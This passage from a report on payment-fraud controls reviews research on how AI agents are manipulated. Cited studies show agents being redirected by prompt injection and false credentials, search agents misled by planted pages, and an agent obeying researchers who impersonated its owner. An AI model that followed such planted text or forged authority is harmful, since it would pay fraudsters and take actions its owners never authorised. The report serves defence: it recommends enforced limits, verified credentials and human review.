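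The machine-readable marks are the most promising part for a defender. If a fraudster uses a mainstream voice service that adds the required mark, software might detect it in a recording. But the fraudster can choose a tool that adds no mark, and a telephone line may destroy one. A detected mark is therefore good evidence that AI made the recording, but its absence is almost no evidence either way.

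EU law may restrict how companies use deepfakes to test their staff. An organisation that clones its chief executive's voice for a test is making a deepfake, and Article 50 of the AI Act requires disclosure no later than a person's first exposure to it. On a plain reading, an explanation after the test comes too late. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* describes the Commission's approach to what counts as a deepfake as strict. A company in the EU should take legal advice before running such a test, or use a human actor instead.

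### How strong the evidence is

No control here has evidence as strong as a large randomised trial would give. The grades in the table are for the evidence that each control prevents payment fraud, which can be weak even when the reasoning for the control is strong.

| Control | Best support | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Call-back verification | Clear mechanism, official advice, several incidents | Strong reasoning, little data |
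| Dual authorisation with a separate check | Clear mechanism, one alleged fraud stopped by a back office | Strong reasoning, little data |
| Payee-name checks | Falling British losses from invoice fraud | Observational; weak for staged deals |
| Holding periods | Branch interventions and frozen transfers | Observational and indirect |
| Limits on secrecy, protection for staff | Experiments on obedience and dissent | Reasoning from other settings |
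| Code words and agreed questions | A few incidents | Anecdotal |
| Detectors and challenge tests | Laboratory tests | Measured, but results age quickly |
| Security keys for work accounts | One large company's record | Observational; protects logins only |
| Signed media, legal disclosure | How the technology and law work | No evidence on fraud losses |

A company with little money should probably start with the first two controls in the table, which need no new technology and work the same way whether the impostor is a person or an AI. The detectors have more published measurements than call-backs because researchers can test software on recordings without involving a finance department, so the difference doesn't show that detectors are the better purchase.

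A large company could test call-backs by randomly assigning half its payment teams to have a separate employee make the calls, while the other half make their own. It could send both groups dummy payment requests, then compare how many each group approved and how long genuine payments took.

### When staff bypass the rule

If a control slows every payment, staff will soon find ways around it. They send requests to the approver who never asks questions, or record a call-back they didn't make because they feel sure the supplier is genuine.

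Companies can reduce the temptation to skip checks by checking fewer payments and checking those properly. Regular payments to accounts that haven't changed can go through quickly. When a deal has a known completion date, the treasury can register and verify the new account weeks ahead, so that a hold causes no delay on the day. If a payment can't wait, a more senior person who has had no contact with the requester should have to approve the exception, which should never depend on the requester's own authority.

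An auditor can compare the call-back log with the telephone records for, say, 30 recent payments to new accounts. If all 30 calls took place, the true share of skipped calls could still be as high as about 10%. The share will be higher during a fraud because a fraudster, unlike an ordinary supplier, tries to make the employee skip the call.

The auditor can also ask how often staff delayed a genuine request from a senior executive in the past year. If they never did, either the executives follow the procedure perfectly or staff are afraid to apply it to them. The auditor can find out which by checking how staff handled the executives' last few urgent payment requests.

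## What changes when the recipient is an AI agent

Organisations now let AI agents read mail, screen requests, compare suppliers and place orders, so a fraudster can use a false title or a fake majority on software instead of an employee. In experiments, many models dropped correct answers when others disagreed, and some bought from sellers with invented credentials, even though an agent has no job to lose and nobody to feel awkward in front of.

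### Conformity in language models

In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) tested 12 openly available models that can read images on Asch's line task and similar tasks with colours and dots. For each model, they used only pictures that it always judged correctly on its own. They then told the model that other participants had chosen the wrong option, and measured how likely it was to do the same.

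Every model conformed to some extent. In people, conformity levels off at about three opponents, but in most of these models it kept rising as the group grew to ten, and some eventually gave the wrong answer almost every time. Dissent reduced conformity, as it had in Asch's experiments. In the model that Bellina and colleagues examined most closely, conformity fell markedly when a fifth of the other answers were correct and almost disappeared when half were.

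Describing the other participants as scientists, judges or police officers raised models' conformity by about 15% on average, while describing them as children or chatbots lowered it. Telling a model that it belonged to the same group as the others had a larger effect, up to nearly 60%, even when the group was identified only by a letter of the alphabet. A message that seems to come from inside the company might therefore sway an agent more than one from an outside expert, though the experiments did not involve workplace requests.

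Most of the models also conformed more when told that the others would see their answers. This looks like normative influence, where people conform to avoid disapproval, but the models may just be reproducing how people in their training data respond to an audience.

These models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones and had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason first. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how an agent that can reason before acting would behave.

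In *Who Has the Final Say?*, Arlinghaus, Kenneweg and colleagues (2025) tested a larger commercial model, GPT-4o, on a hiring decision. The model compared two candidates for a job as an airline pilot, said which was more suitable, and then made a final choice. In some runs, the researchers told it before the final choice that one other person, or all eight members of a group, preferred the other candidate.

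| Opinions the model received | Final choice differed from its first judgement |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3% |
| One person disagreed | 40.2% |
| Eight people disagreed | 99.9% |

GPT-4o gave up strong preferences as readily as weak ones. Without other opinions, it chose one candidate at least 99% of the time against any rival, but when eight opponents disagreed with it, it switched in all but one of 1,135 runs. Some of the candidates were about equally good, and switching between those is not a serious fault.

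Arlinghaus and colleagues advise asking a model for its judgement before showing it anyone else's. That alone is not enough, because GPT-4o gave its judgement first in this experiment and still abandoned it. Writing an answer down first had helped Deutsch and Gerard's students. An organisation that follows the advice should save the model's first answer and compare it with the final one.

Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond one old model. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, had one agent decide after hearing from other agents. Its accuracy fell when more of them argued for the wrong answer, when they were more capable models, and when their arguments were longer.

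Changing an agent's instructions may not do much to reduce conformity. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes agents, built on eight different models, that privately disagreed with what their group seemed to think. Removing an instruction to fit in lowered conformity by about 14 percentage points on average, and removing a statement that the others were supportive lowered it by only about three. Even after the researchers removed both, agents still conformed just from seeing the conversation.

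Conformity can also outlast its cause. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports simulations in which a few agents with fixed opinions converted the rest of the group. The others kept the new opinion after the researchers removed those agents. The simulations were very simple and had nothing at stake, but a company that removes a compromised agent should still check what that agent told the others.

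### Shopping agents and false credentials

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, used a simulated market to test whether authority and social proof cues would lead AI agents to spend money. Agents acting for customers searched for restaurants or contractors, negotiated with the sellers' agents and paid. Some sellers claimed false awards and certificates, and others invented reviews and customer numbers. A third group used prompt injection, planting text that a model may mistake for an instruction.

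These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted them, although strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models did much worse. Prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the dishonest seller, and the small models also paid dishonest sellers more when those sellers displayed false credentials or claimed to be popular.

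Every model, including those that resisted false credentials, strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 always did so in some conditions. A dishonest seller could therefore do well just by replying quickly. An agent that pays before a second offer arrives also misses information that might have shown the first was a bad deal.

Counting how often an agent picks the product with a cue can hide how much cues differ in strength. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave models a choice between two matched products, added a sentence such as an expert's recommendation to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six of the cues looked equally strong because models chose the product with the cue at least 95% of the time. But the price increase needed to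 cancel these cues ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

Most of the models were older ones such as GPT-4o. Some of the premium may also be justified, since it is reasonable to pay slightly more for a product that experts really do recommend, but the models had no way to check whether they did. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), which found that invented clinical trials and endorsements swayed AI recommendations, calls on platforms to develop ways to verify such claims.

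Appeals to authority can also weaken a model's refusals of requests that it should decline, according to research that Buecheler and colleagues review.

### Tests on models from 2026

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, several released in 2026, on questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They placed false pages among real search results and recorded how often the agent recommended the product or service those pages promoted.

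| What the false pages imitated | Average success | Success against the most susceptible model |
|---|---|---|
| One authoritative source | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Several separate sources that agreed | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| An authority, and other sources citing it | 37.2% | 75.0% |

None of these attacks worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Gemini 3 Flash was the most susceptible overall. The researchers used one false page for the first attack and three for each of the others, so the table doesn't show that agreement is a stronger cue than authority. They also assumed that the false pages would reach the top of the search results, which a real attacker would have to achieve.

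Success rose with the number of apparently different sources, but not when the same source appeared repeatedly. Repetition misled people in Weaver and colleagues' experiments, so the models did better in that respect. But like Wilder's students, they took variety among the sources as a sign that the sources were independent.

A good result on one task may not carry over to another. GPT-5.4-mini recommended the attackers' choice in only 0.8% of the main tests. But when asked whether to install an add-on for an AI agent, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted fabricated add-ons in 17 of 18 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake, rejecting a genuine agent system in eight of ten cases with no attack. These samples are small, but a company choosing a model to screen payment requests should test it on that task.

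### Why several AI reviewers may not be independent

A company might have several models review each request and act only if they agree. This helps more if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of tests, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

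A majority vote among models can therefore be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often went against it.

A standard formula estimates how many independent reviewers would provide as much information as a given panel:

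*effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]*

If n reviewers make errors with an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, they are worth n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent reviewers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when each judged which of two answers was better. The three models were therefore worth 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent reviewers. A company could add any number of models with that correlation and the total would stay below 1.8.

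Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were worth about 2.2 independent reviewers. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the errors may have been reasonable disagreements. But even on the pairs where people mostly agreed, the models were worth only about 2.7 reviewers.

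To see what this could mean for fraud, suppose one AI reviewer misses 10% of fraudulent requests and the company adds a second, either of which can stop a payment. The chance that both miss a fraud is the product of their miss rates plus an amount that depends on the correlation. The last two rows use correlations from Hossain and colleagues' tests:

| Second reviewer | Frauds that both miss |
|---|---|
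| None | 10% |
| Misses 10%, unrelated errors | 1% |
| Misses 10%, correlation 0.56 | 6.0% |
| Misses 34%, correlation 0.07 | 4.4% |

The weakest reviewer in the table adds more protection than a strong one that makes the same mistakes as the first reviewer. It has the same miss rate as the smaller open models in Hossain and colleagues' tests, whose errors had little in common with those of the leading models. It would probably also stop many genuine payments, which a company would need to weigh against the frauds it caught.

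Mixing strong and weak models doesn't always improve a majority vote. On one set of questions, the three leading models voting together were right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of 11 models. On another set, the mixed panel did better, scoring 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

None of these studies had the models review forged requests. An attacker could make the problem worse by refining a message until it got past one widely available model, because the message would then have a good chance of getting past similar ones.

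### Verified credentials instead of claims

An agent should accept a sender's claim of authority only when other software has verified it. In an experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers posed as an agent's owner in a new channel. The agent relied mainly on the display name and the tone of the conversation, and carried out actions that only the owner should have been able to order. The study suggests giving the agent its owner's permanent user ID as a partial remedy, though this works only on platforms that have such IDs.

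*Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), which put the same identity claims to four AI assistants, argues that a well-informed description of a system is not a credential. It adds that even if a model misidentifies a user, the system can still correctly limit what that user may obtain. This requires storing the permissions where the conversation can't change them.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes using digital signatures to verify an agent's authority. An agent may act for someone only if that person owns it and has given it the specific permission, and the permission hasn't expired or been revoked. Software can check each condition without interpreting any persuasive text. Bansal and colleagues note that Google's payment protocol for AI agents similarly uses signed mandates.

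The security of digital signatures is well established, but none of this work measured whether such credentials reduce fraud losses. They also would not stop a fraud like the one at Fideuram, where the chairman could have signed the order with his own valid credential.

### Separate sources instead of voices

Chen and colleagues partly tested the idea of making agents count sources by instructing models to examine their sources and check claims against one another. This made the attacks less successful but did not stop them. A model that reads five pages may be unable to tell that one person wrote them all.

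Ordinary software could label everything that came through the requester as one source before the model reads it, applying the counting rule suggested earlier for employees. It could also always add a record the company already holds, such as the supplier's existing bank details. Bellina and colleagues' results on dissent suggest that one contrary source might help a good deal, but none of these studies tested either measure on payment requests.

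### Limits and a person to ask

The case for limiting what an agent may do alone rests on reasoning rather than trials, but the reasoning is strong. If an agent can prepare a payment but cannot release money to a new account, deceiving it is not enough to cause the loss. The payment system should enforce that limit, because if the limit is only an instruction to the model, a clever message might persuade the model to ignore it. Any spending limit should apply to the combined spending of all the company's agents, since copies of one model are likely to fall for the same trick.

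The software around a model can make it safer or less safe. Chen and colleagues ran three of the models in OpenClaw, a widely used program for running agents, with its default settings. Attacks became less successful against two of them, but forged authority became more successful against Gemini 3 Flash. A company therefore needs to test the complete system it plans to use.

Requests that exceed an agent's limits should go to a person through a separate channel. Bansal and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in high-stakes transactions but did not test this. The person reviewing the request should see the original and check it against the company's own records, because an agent that has accepted a lie may repeat it in a clear, confident summary. Someone who reads only that summary is in the same position as a second approver who joined the fake call.

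Too many exceptions would overload the reviewer, so a company should measure how many genuine requests its agent refuses or refers to them, as well as how many frauds it accepts.

Such tests are much easier to run on agents than on employees. Most firms have too few staff to measure a small improvement, but they can run an automated test thousands of times. The agent can receive the same request with and without an authority cue or a second voice, and nobody needs debriefing. The tests should use many different requests, since thousands of runs of one message reveal little about how the agent will respond to another. Firms should repeat the tests whenever the supplier updates the model.
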